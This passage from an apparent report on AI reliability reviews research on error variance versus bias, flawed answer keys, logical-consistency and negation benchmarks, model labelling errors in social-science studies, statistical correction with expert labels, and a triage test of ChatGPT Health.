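Repeatable output helps engineers find faults, because they can reproduce exactly what a system did, but the output can still be wrong. A model that gave the right answer to 97.8% of the exam's questions and always repeated its answers would pass between 91.2% and 97.8% of the families, depending on whether its wrong answers were spread out or bunched together. Astra, whose answers vary, passes 92.4%. Removing the variation could therefore raise its score by several points without making its answers more accurate on average.

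With a fixed procedure, an operator could also no longer spot errors by comparing runs. The procedure guarantees the same answer only for exactly the same input, so the result may change if a customer adds a comma.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A model can fail a family on the exam because it wavers on one question or because it gets one variant wrong every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a way of separating these two kinds of error. They borrow a standard formula from statistics:

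error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. For a question with one right answer, each run scores 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p).

| Chance of a right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
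|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. To calculate it for a whole test, they add up the variance over all questions and divide by the total error. Of the two agents with a 90% average described earlier, the one that occasionally fails each task has an error-incoherence of 90%, and the one that always fails the same task has an error-incoherence of zero.

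They use this squared version for programming tasks, where the code passes or fails each automatic test. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses probabilities. To get the average answer, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each option over many runs, then rescale these means to add up to one. Bias² is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the right answer and this average. Variance is the mean divergence between the average and the individual runs. Other ways of splitting error into bias and variance gave similar results.

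Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples shown before the question each time, so the variance there reflects differences in input as well as run-to-run variation.

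Their clearest finding is that the share of error from variance rises with the length of the reasoning. When they sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, errors were least consistent on the questions with the longest reasoning. Errors were also less consistent when agents took more actions to fix software. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so they also compared runs of the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in runs with above-median reasoning than in shorter ones, but accuracy was about the same. An unusually long chain of reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

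Telling the models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to graduate-level science questions also helped, reducing variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers while leaving bias the same. An agent that acts on the outside world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

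The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, errors became more consistent as Qwen3 models got larger, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate a simple optimization procedure, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

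### Objections to the split

Much of the criticism is about that last step. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that "incoherence" suggests confused behavior, when the measure is only the fraction of the error that is variance. A model with almost no errors can score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The table above supports this objection, because a model that improves from 50% to 90% on a question becomes more "incoherent" by this measure. RobertM also thinks that the results on model size are mixed at best and are very little evidence about far more capable future systems.

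One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He argued that the measure was always about what the remaining errors look like, not how many there are, and that the link with task length is extremely robust.

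The link between longer reasoning and more varied answers is hard to dispute, but its cause is not settled. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on how the questions are built, not on the models. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of a question's options, whereas longer arguments can plausibly support more of them, so runs with long reasoning would end in more varied answers. Comparing runs of the same question doesn't rule this out.

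*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together agents that lose track of earlier information, agents that never look for the information they need, and agents that have it but still choose badly. The post predicts that the first kind is the most common, though this is still a guess. It proposes a sensible test, which is to repeat the relevant information just before the decision and see whether the error disappears.

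Splitting error into bias and variance is useful for structured tasks even if the larger conclusions are wrong. When a task has a known right answer, both are clear, and they call for different remedies. An operator should check how much of the error is variance before paying for repeated answers. The finding about length is less helpful here because it comes from difficult science questions and long programming tasks, and it may not apply to a model that reads an invoice. For agents, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* also finds a large gap between solving a task once and solving it every time.

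### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measurements rely on the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked the keys of 15 older benchmarks on which models had come close to a perfect score. They ran several models on each benchmark and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory.

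Researchers checked a sample of 300 grade-school math problems from the benchmark GSM8K, removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. One faulty problem gives the number of stalls as ten in its first sentence and twenty in its second. In SVAMP, another set of simple math problems, they removed 27 of 300 and corrected three. In one faulty SVAMP problem, the text states that you had 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags you had, but the answer key has 2. On most of the 15 benchmarks they checked, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

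Their counts are minimums, because the method finds a fault only if some model disagrees with the answer key. If every model misreads an ambiguous question in the same way as the person who wrote the key, nobody reviews the question.

Real failures remained after the cleaning. The models were those available in January 2025, so the rates are out of date, but one pattern is a good example of bias. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time, and asking again would have produced the same mistake.

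Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of questions and the model is wrong for 0.5%. The measured error rate is then about 2.5%, and four fifths of it comes from the key. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to about 2.1%. Repeating the questions doesn't expose the problem, because even a model that is always right will be marked wrong on every run of a question with a wrong key. These repeated failures look like bias when errors are split into bias and variance.

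Scores such as family pass^4 magnify the effect of wrong answer keys, since one wrong key fails a whole family of four. If 1% of the keys were wrong, and each was in a different family, a perfect model would score 96%. Humanity's First Exam has some protection against this, because at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly. Still, its mug question asks about mugs "in the forefront", and people could reasonably disagree about which mugs those are. Astra failed about ten families, so three flawed questions could explain almost a third of its failures. Outsiders can check only 112 of the 544 questions, because Google keeps the rest private to stop developers from training on them.

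## Experiments with logically linked questions

A test that only looks for contradictions between a model's own answers doesn't use an answer key, so errors in a key can't distort it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method, intended for models that outperform the people who would otherwise grade them.

### Checks that need no answer key

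A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together in the way the correct answers must. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of winning can't be higher than its chance of surviving. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

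Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program (not a language model) that plays far better than any human. When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The program rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.6% of 200,000 random positions, its rating changed by more than 0.25 when they turned the board. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the failures by a factor of only three to seven. Deliberately searching for bad cases found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Even a superhuman system can therefore make occasional blunders that a novice would notice.

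The results on language models are now out of date. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse in later years, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo, playing a judge, sometimes denied a defendant bail but granted it when the testers added a crime to the defendant's criminal record.

Forecasts are probabilities, so they can be slightly or badly inconsistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how inconsistent they are with scores that are zero only when the forecasts fit together. One score uses arbitrage, which is a guaranteed profit from mismatched prices. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a strike will happen this month and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell the model two bets that each pay $1 if they win, one on a strike for 60 cents and one on no strike for 50 cents. Exactly one bet will win, so the seller collects $1.10, pays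 out $1, and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

### Rewording a question without changing its logic

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) combined linked questions with an answer key. Its benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of questions, 50 in each of seven areas of logic. Each family has a base question and four rewordings. In the family below, every version adds the premise that it is raining.

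| Version | Rule | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

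Some families instead use a rewording suited to their area, such as turning "not both" into "at least one is not". Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand. In April 2026 they tested five models on the questions, running two of the models with and without extended reasoning. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". The temperature was zero for every model except o4-mini, which has no temperature setting.

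| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contra-positive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
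| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The last four columns appear to show how often the answers to a reworded question and its base question agreed. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of pairs in which both answers were right, but their own counts of wrong answers for GPT-5.4 with reasoning contradict that description.

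GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning got 346 of the 350 base questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 211 families. In at least 135 of the other 139, it answered the base question correctly and a reworded one wrongly, so it contradicted itself. This is the benchmark from the earlier example of how contradictions set a lower bound on the error rate. The figures for each type of rewording narrow that rate to between 8.6% and 10.5% of the model's answers. The model failed the reworded questions about ten times as often as the base ones, so testing only the base questions would have badly underestimated its error rate.

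Rewording alone seldom changed GPT-5.4-mini's answers. The model disagreed with its base answer on only 4 of 300 passive versions, but on 80 of 290 contrapositives. Handling a contrapositive takes more than recognizing a paraphrase. The model applies the rule forwards in the base version, from rain to wet ground, but for the contrapositive it has to see that dry ground would contradict the rain.

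Some of the failures may come from ambiguous English rather than bad logic. A person who hears "Is the ground not wet?" could answer "yes" to mean that it is wet. The rewordings are also loosely named. In a family about whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" asks whether someone who denied this would be incorrect. Gu and Chen didn't test people on the same questions, so we don't know how many families an attentive person would fail.

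Five of the seven rows have a family consistency between 85% and 89%. With 350 families, each of these figures has a margin of error of three to four points, so their order means little. But o4-mini is clearly above this range, and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning is clearly below it.

### Why more reasoning did not help GPT-5.4

High reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points. GPT-5.4 passed 303 families with reasoning and a different set of 303 without it.

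| Area of logic | Families passed without reasoning | Families passed with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Conditional fallacies | 42 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Propositional logic | 43 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Quantifiers | 46 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| The three other areas | 147 of 150 | 147 of 150 |

Quantifiers are words such as "all" and "some". With reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, up from 5 without it. The answer key counts every such answer as wrong. The other 131 answers, each a yes or no, were all correct.

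Whether the 119 answers are mistakes depends partly on a convention about empty classes. In everyday speech, "all claims filed on Sunday are fraudulent" implies that some claim filed on Sunday is fraudulent, because people assume there were such claims. In modern formal logic it doesn't, because "all" statements are true of empty classes, so "cannot be determined" is the right answer. Gu and Chen treat the hedged inferences as valid, but their paper doesn't print any quantifier family, so readers can't check whether the answer key assumes that every class has members. If it does, some of the hedging is defensible.

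This defence doesn't apply to most of the failed families, though. GPT-5.4 hedged on 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 double negations, 26 negation flips and 26 quantifier rewordings, but on only five of the remaining 50 questions. So it hedged on all five versions in at most five of the 40 families that contain a hedge. In at least 35, it accepted an inference in one wording and called it undetermined in another. Either the model was inconsistent, or the benchmark is at fault because the versions are not equivalent.

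Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, saw something similar in models from 2024 and earlier. They tested the models on rules of thumb that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". When they asked the models to reason step by step, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points among those that had scored above 75%. In some wrong answers, the models treated an exception as a counterexample, as if the rule had been "all birds fly". Longer reasoning may make a model apply strict logic where the questioner expects an ordinary reading.

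Excluding questions about quantifiers, the built-in reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's family consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%. Telling the models to think step by step instead added 1.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini and nothing for GPT-5.4.

The score also gives no credit for abstention, though a refund desk might value it. On quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would have referred almost half of its cases to a person and decided the rest correctly.

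### Questions that contain "not"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reports much higher failure rates in a study of eight models. The researchers added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?". The questions covered facts, invented family trees, fictional worlds and images. When a model had answered the original question correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated version. In the Spain example, any city except Madrid would be correct.

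Gemma 3 27B, an open model, did best, repeating the original answer in 37% of these cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, at 71%. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated it in 40% and 52% of cases. When models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

It is hard to tell from these rates how often models would make such errors in ordinary use. Few people ask "What is never the capital of India?", and a model may reasonably assume the "never" is a mistake. Yoon and colleagues don't report human answers for comparison or say how much reasoning the commercial models did. GPT-5.6 Luna also filtered the questions and graded the answers, as well as taking the test. The grading is probably sound, because Luna agreed with most human graders on whether an answer was a repeat in 98% of a sample.

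Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the open models for the cause. When a question contains "not", some components retrieve the original answer less strongly, while others support the general category and a few favorite answers within it. The model does not seem to work out the original answer and then exclude it. For example, a model whose favorite is "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a given country's capital tends to be right when the country is Spain but wrong when it is France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their favorite. They also repeated it more often when they were more confident of it. A direct test found no sign of stronger retrieval in the failed cases, as would be expected if strong retrieval were overpowering the "not".

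Training can reduce the problem. The researchers used one benchmark to train Gemma 3 12B to shift further from its original answer the more confident it had been in that answer. On the other five benchmarks, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 87%, but largely by teaching the model to repeat the same few replacements.

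In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that base models also did poorly on negation and consistency, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some checks.

Other evidence suggests that strong models handle "not" well when they only have to judge a conclusion. Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models premises such as "birds fly", "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety doesn't fly", and asked whether they could infer that Tweety flies. On average, the models answered this type of question correctly 87% of the time. Models that scored above 90% overall were generally stable on patterns with negation, though two versions of GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three patterns. On CRTBench, answers to the flipped question were also consistent with the base answer 92% to 99% of the time.

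The high scores on default reasoning call for some caution, because many models seem to have leaned towards "yes". When Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked questions such as whether "Tweety flies" follows deductively from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", only about 25% of the answers were a correct "no". But a habit of saying "yes" can't explain the models' success with the flightless Tweety, because the right answer there is also "no".

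The two sets of results are compatible because producing an answer to a negated question is a different task from judging a statement that contains "not". Most structured tasks are the second kind. An operator who needs to know which documents a customer does not have to send can ask the model to label each document "required" or "not required", then use ordinary software to select those labelled "not required".

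### Whether errors become more like human fallacies

People make some logical mistakes in predictable ways. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60% of people in one experiment said yes, but that doesn't follow, because John may have the queen and Sally may have a king as well. The erotetic theory of reasoning explains this by supposing that people treat an "either-or" statement as a question and new information as its answer. The king matches the first option, so they drop the second too early.

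In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. The problems had invented settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory. The researchers asked 38 models released up to early 2025 what, if anything, followed from each problem, then used other software to check whether each conclusion was logically valid.

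Among the wrong answers, the share that matched the predicted fallacy was higher for models with better ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36, and with 38 models a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The share of correct answers, which averaged 41% and ranged from 19% to 92%, had no correlation with the ratings.

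The measure describes only the mix of errors, like the share of error from variance discussed earlier, so it doesn't show that better models commit more fallacies. The number of fallacies showed no significant trend. The problems were selected because the theory predicts that people will get them wrong, so we can infer little from a low score about ordinary logic questions. The standard for correctness is also lenient, since merely repeating a premise counts as drawing a valid conclusion.

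Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which doesn't change what logically follows from them. This turned between 20% and 88% of each model's fallacies into correct answers, and reordering has a similar effect on people. This is probably the more useful result for an operator. If a decision changes when the same facts are given in a different order, something is wrong with it, and the operator can check for this without knowing the correct answer.

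Few of the 38 models were built for reasoning, so the correlation mostly describes models that answer without extended reasoning, and it may not hold for the reasoning models that have since replaced them. The published test statistics imply that one reasoning model, o1-mini, committed only two of the predicted fallacies, compared with 25 for GPT-4.5 and nearly 90 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A low count does not prove good logic, however, because an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo committed only 26 and made other errors instead.

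### Which inconsistencies persist in reasoning models

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave reasoning and non-reasoning models the same tests, which helps to show which inconsistencies reasoning removes and which remain. In one test, they described an invented map by giving the position of each of 20 places relative to the next, then asked how pairs of places lay relative to each other. GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of about 72%, while the reasoning model o4-mini scored 0% for east-west relations and 3% for north-south ones. GPT-4o also scored 0% when it was given the coordinates of every place, so its difficulty was in chaining many relations together.

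They also gave models sets of directions that could not all be true, and asked them either to infer how two places were related or to point out the contradiction. GPT-4o identified the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. Every case contained a contradiction, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100%. The test measures only false negatives, but false positives would also matter to anyone who wanted a model to screen records for conflicts.

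Reasoning helped much less when models had to recall the facts from memory. Lin and colleagues took 20 artworks and asked which of each pair came out first, presenting every pair in both orders. Their method had to reverse 28 of o4-mini's 380 answers to put them into a consistent order, compared with 8 of GPT-4o's and 7 of DeepSeek-R1's. A model that is unsure of a date may recall one year in one conversation and another in the next, and careful reasoning within each conversation can't prevent that. Better knowledge is not always enough either. Training Llama 3 8B on the dates raised its recall from 15% to 80% but left its inconsistency almost unchanged.

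Failures with contrapositives, nested negations, long chains of relations and plain contradictions occur mainly in small models and in models running without extended reasoning. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may bring these failures back. GPT-5.4 failed half of the nested-negation families without reasoning and 6% with it. Reasoning models still show two kinds of inconsistency. They may hedge on one wording of an "all" or "some" question but not on another, and they may recall uncertain facts differently each time. Clearer rules and a "cannot decide" answer that sends the case to a person should help with the hedging, and supplying the facts in the prompt should help with the recall. It is still unclear whether reasoning helps with open questions that contain "not".

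The few remaining errors have no such clear cause. Even o4-mini failed 11 of the 350 CRTBench families and got roughly 1% to 3% of its answers wrong. That model dates from April 2025, and none of these logic tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam does include them, but it doesn't vary the logical form of a rule.

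## Classification measured against reference labels

Consistency tests can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, so a tester also needs reference labels. Much of the evidence comes from researchers in the social sciences and humanities, who increasingly use models to label large collections of speeches, tweets and news articles that research assistants used to label by hand.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

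Accuracy combines all the classes, so it helps to calculate a miss rate for each one, which is the share of its items that the model put somewhere else. The refund screen described earlier was 95.2% accurate, but it missed 20% of the fraudulent claims and only 4% of the honest ones. Many studies report F1, which combines precision with recall (one minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

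For the fraudulent claims, precision was 51% and recall was 80%, so F1 was only 62.5%.

Current models show similar gaps. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had several models label American legislators' tweets as civil or uncivil. The best generative model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-mini, mislabelled 16% of the civil tweets and 47% of the uncivil ones. Google's Gemma 4 mislabelled fewer uncivil tweets but more civil ones, so choosing between them depends on which mistake matters more.

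The problem is worst when the category is rare. Precision depends on how common the category is:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of items that belong to the category, s is the share of those that the model flags, and f is the share of all other items that it flags by mistake. Suppose one item in 1,000 belongs to the category and the model correctly classifies 99% of the items in each class. Out of 100,000 items, it flags 99 of the 100 that belong to the category, but also 999 of the 99,900 that don't. About 91% of its flags are false alarms, although its accuracy is 99%.

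| False positive rate | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 9% |

Catching the one missed case would hardly change the first row. Only a lower false positive rate would help, and a small test can't show whether a model's rate is lower. A model that makes no false alarms on 300 negative items could still have a false positive rate as high as 1%.

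Test samples often make precision look better than it will be in use. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to balance the categories in the test set so that common ones don't dominate the result. This is sensible for measuring miss rates, but the classifier above would have a precision of 99% on a balanced sample, so an operator has to recalculate precision using the rare class's real frequency. Averages over classes can also mislead. Weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, is 99.4% for this classifier, while F1 for the rare class alone is 17%.

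### A large labelling job with few errors

Models can label very accurately when the categories are clear. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2026), Morin and Marttinen Larsson studied how the English verb "consider" has changed over two centuries. In October 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 all 99,406 lines containing the verb in a historical collection of American texts. The model first separated evaluations ("they consider him intelligent") from other uses ("she considered her options"). It then sorted the 44,527 evaluations by whether the writer used "as", "to be" or neither. The two rounds took about 59 hours and cost $104.

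To check the results, the researchers labelled random samples that covered every decade and genre in proportion. GPT-5 was right on 1,440 of 1,454 lines in the first round (99.04%) and 1,416 of 1,428 in the second (99.16%). At these rates, roughly 1,300 labels in the whole job would be wrong. The sample contained no errors in most of the roughly 85 combinations of decade and genre. The worst combination in the first round scored 91.3%, which could be two errors in 23 lines.

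Several features of the task helped the model score well. The prompt gave it a simple test for identifying an evaluation, which was to check whether "to be" or "as" could be inserted after the object without changing the meaning. The researchers tried the prompt on three samples of 100 lines before the full run and found that accuracy fell when they sent 200 lines at a time instead of 100. They also set the reference labels themselves, so the scores measure agreement with the people who wrote the instructions.

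The two classes were also close in size, with evaluations making up 45% of the lines. In an earlier sample from the web, Morin and Marttinen Larsson found that only 11.5% were evaluations. If GPT-5 were wrong on 1% of each class, its precision would be about 99% on the historical texts and 93% on the web sample.

### How wrong labels become wrong conclusions

Researchers usually want to compare groups, so it matters where the errors fall. Suppose a category makes up a share p₁ of one group of texts and p₂ of another, and the model has the same miss rate m and false positive rate f in both. The difference it measures is then

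measured difference = (p₁ − p₂) · (1 − m − f)

When a model's error rates are the same in two groups, its errors only shrink a real difference between them. A 1% miss rate and a 1% false positive rate shrink it by just 2%. Error rates that differ between the groups can create a difference that doesn't exist. In a made-up example, two groups each have 2,000 texts, with 10% in the category. A model finds all of those but wrongly flags 1% of the other texts in one group and 4% in the other. It is almost 98% accurate overall, but its labels give shares of 10.9% and 13.6%, a statistically significant difference on a standard test.

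Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They use "hacking" to mean that the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong result, whether or not anyone intended it. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, and compared the two conclusions.

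They combined three error rates into one measure of risk:

risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The first rate is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The other two are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one, so dividing by two gives both sets equal weight.

| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Risk |
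|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Without correction, model labels led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The smallest models did barely better than random labels, though random labels nearly always fail by missing real differences. The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humor and above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

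High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, labels with a weighted F1 of 93% still carried a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Changing the style of the prompt made little difference on average, but it gave a dishonest researcher many chances to get a preferred answer. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

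These rates are for 2024 and 2025 models that could write at most 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Many of the wrong conclusions came from borderline cases, where a few changed labels can move a result across the conventional threshold for significance. Near that threshold, the rate of false differences approached 70%. A second set of human labels might also have changed some of these results, although Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

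They also found no significant correlation between the risk and agreement among human annotators, and concluded that high agreement is no reason to trust a model with a task. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because they had removed the items on which annotators disagreed before the analysis. This left perfect agreement on most of the tasks for which they could measure it, so there was little variation in agreement for the risk to correlate with.

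### Models that make the same mistakes

Newer models still make mistakes, and different models often make the same ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared models on three tasks: finding uncivil tweets, finding political threats in articles, and classifying the tone of campaign advertisements. They measured the overlap in each pair's errors by dividing the number of texts both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. An overlap of 1 means the two models failed on exactly the same texts.

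Among the five best generative models on each task, the average overlap in errors was 0.52 for the tweets and 0.63 for the threats. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 0.13 and 0.12. All five models were wrong about 298 of the tweets, or 10.3%, so a majority vote among them would have got those wrong too.

RoBERTa, a much smaller and older kind of model that the researchers had trained on labelled examples from each task, made rather different mistakes from the generative models. Its overlap with them was 0.24 on the tweets and 0.27 on the threats, and it correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets. It missed 26% of the articles that contained a threat, while the best generative model missed 54%, but it missed 82% of those that the experts had labelled "unclear", against 52%.

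The shared errors produced a wrong answer in one analysis. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used the labels to estimate whether Republican legislators' tweets were more uncivil than Democrats', controlling for the legislators' chamber and gender. All ten combinations of generative model and prompt showed more incivility among Republicans, and eight of the ten results were statistically significant. The experts' labels gave an estimate in the opposite direction, and RoBERTa's labels gave nearly the same result as the experts'. Comparing all ten combinations would not have revealed the error, since they agreed on the direction.

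The distortion in the results varied by task and could not have been predicted from the models' general ability. On the threats task, GPT-5.5 with examples in its prompt came very close to the expert result, while some other models overstated or understated the trend. On the advertisements task, the best models agreed with the experts and the others overstated the effect.

### What expert labels can repair

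Statisticians can correct such results if experts label a random sample of the texts. In design-based supervised learning, the method that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested, each text in the expert sample gets a corrected value:

corrected value = model's label + (expert's label − model's label) / π

Here π is the probability that a text is chosen for the sample, and texts outside the sample keep the model's label. If experts check one text in ten, each error they find counts ten times, because it represents about nine more errors in the texts nobody checked. The correction works however bad the model's labels are, as long as the sample is random. It fails if the experts pick the easiest or most recent texts.

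On the tweets, the correction brought every model's estimate to within about 0.02 of the expert result, even for a model that had mislabelled 48% of them, but the estimates became less precise. When experts labelled 10% of the tweets, the 95% confidence interval had an average width of 0.30 for the best generative model and 0.46 for the worst. It was narrower, at 0.25, when the estimate used the same expert labels and no model. When experts labelled every tweet, the width was 0.08.

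Adding the generative models' labels therefore made the estimate worse than discarding them. Combining three models only brought the interval back to about its width with the expert labels alone. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera explain that a model helps only when its error per text is smaller than the variation in the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained. For a yes-or-no category with frequency p, that variation is at most about p(1 − p). If 10% of texts belong to the category, the model must mislabel fewer than about 9% of all texts, and if 1% belong, fewer than about 1%. Labeling every text "no" would give roughly the same error rate. GPT-5's labels for "consider" easily meet the condition, with an error rate of about 1% against a limit of almost 25%.

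Baumann and colleagues also found that human labels alone were hard to improve on. With only 100 human labels and no model, the analysis found a false difference for about 10% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, compared with 30% to 40% when uncorrected model labels were added. Correction reduced the false differences, in some cases to the conventional 5%, but the share of real differences that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error was still about 20%, so a small sample of human labels doesn't solve the problem either.

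Correction also works only for totals and comparisons. A refund desk could use it to estimate how much fraud there is, but the individual customer claims the model mislabelled would still have the wrong label.

### Medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage, which is recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, can be fatal, while over-triage wastes time and fills emergency departments. A system that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage, so judging a system requires both rates.

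In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, giving 960 responses in total. Three physicians independently set the reference level of urgency for each case, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels, but it over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, in some of which it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

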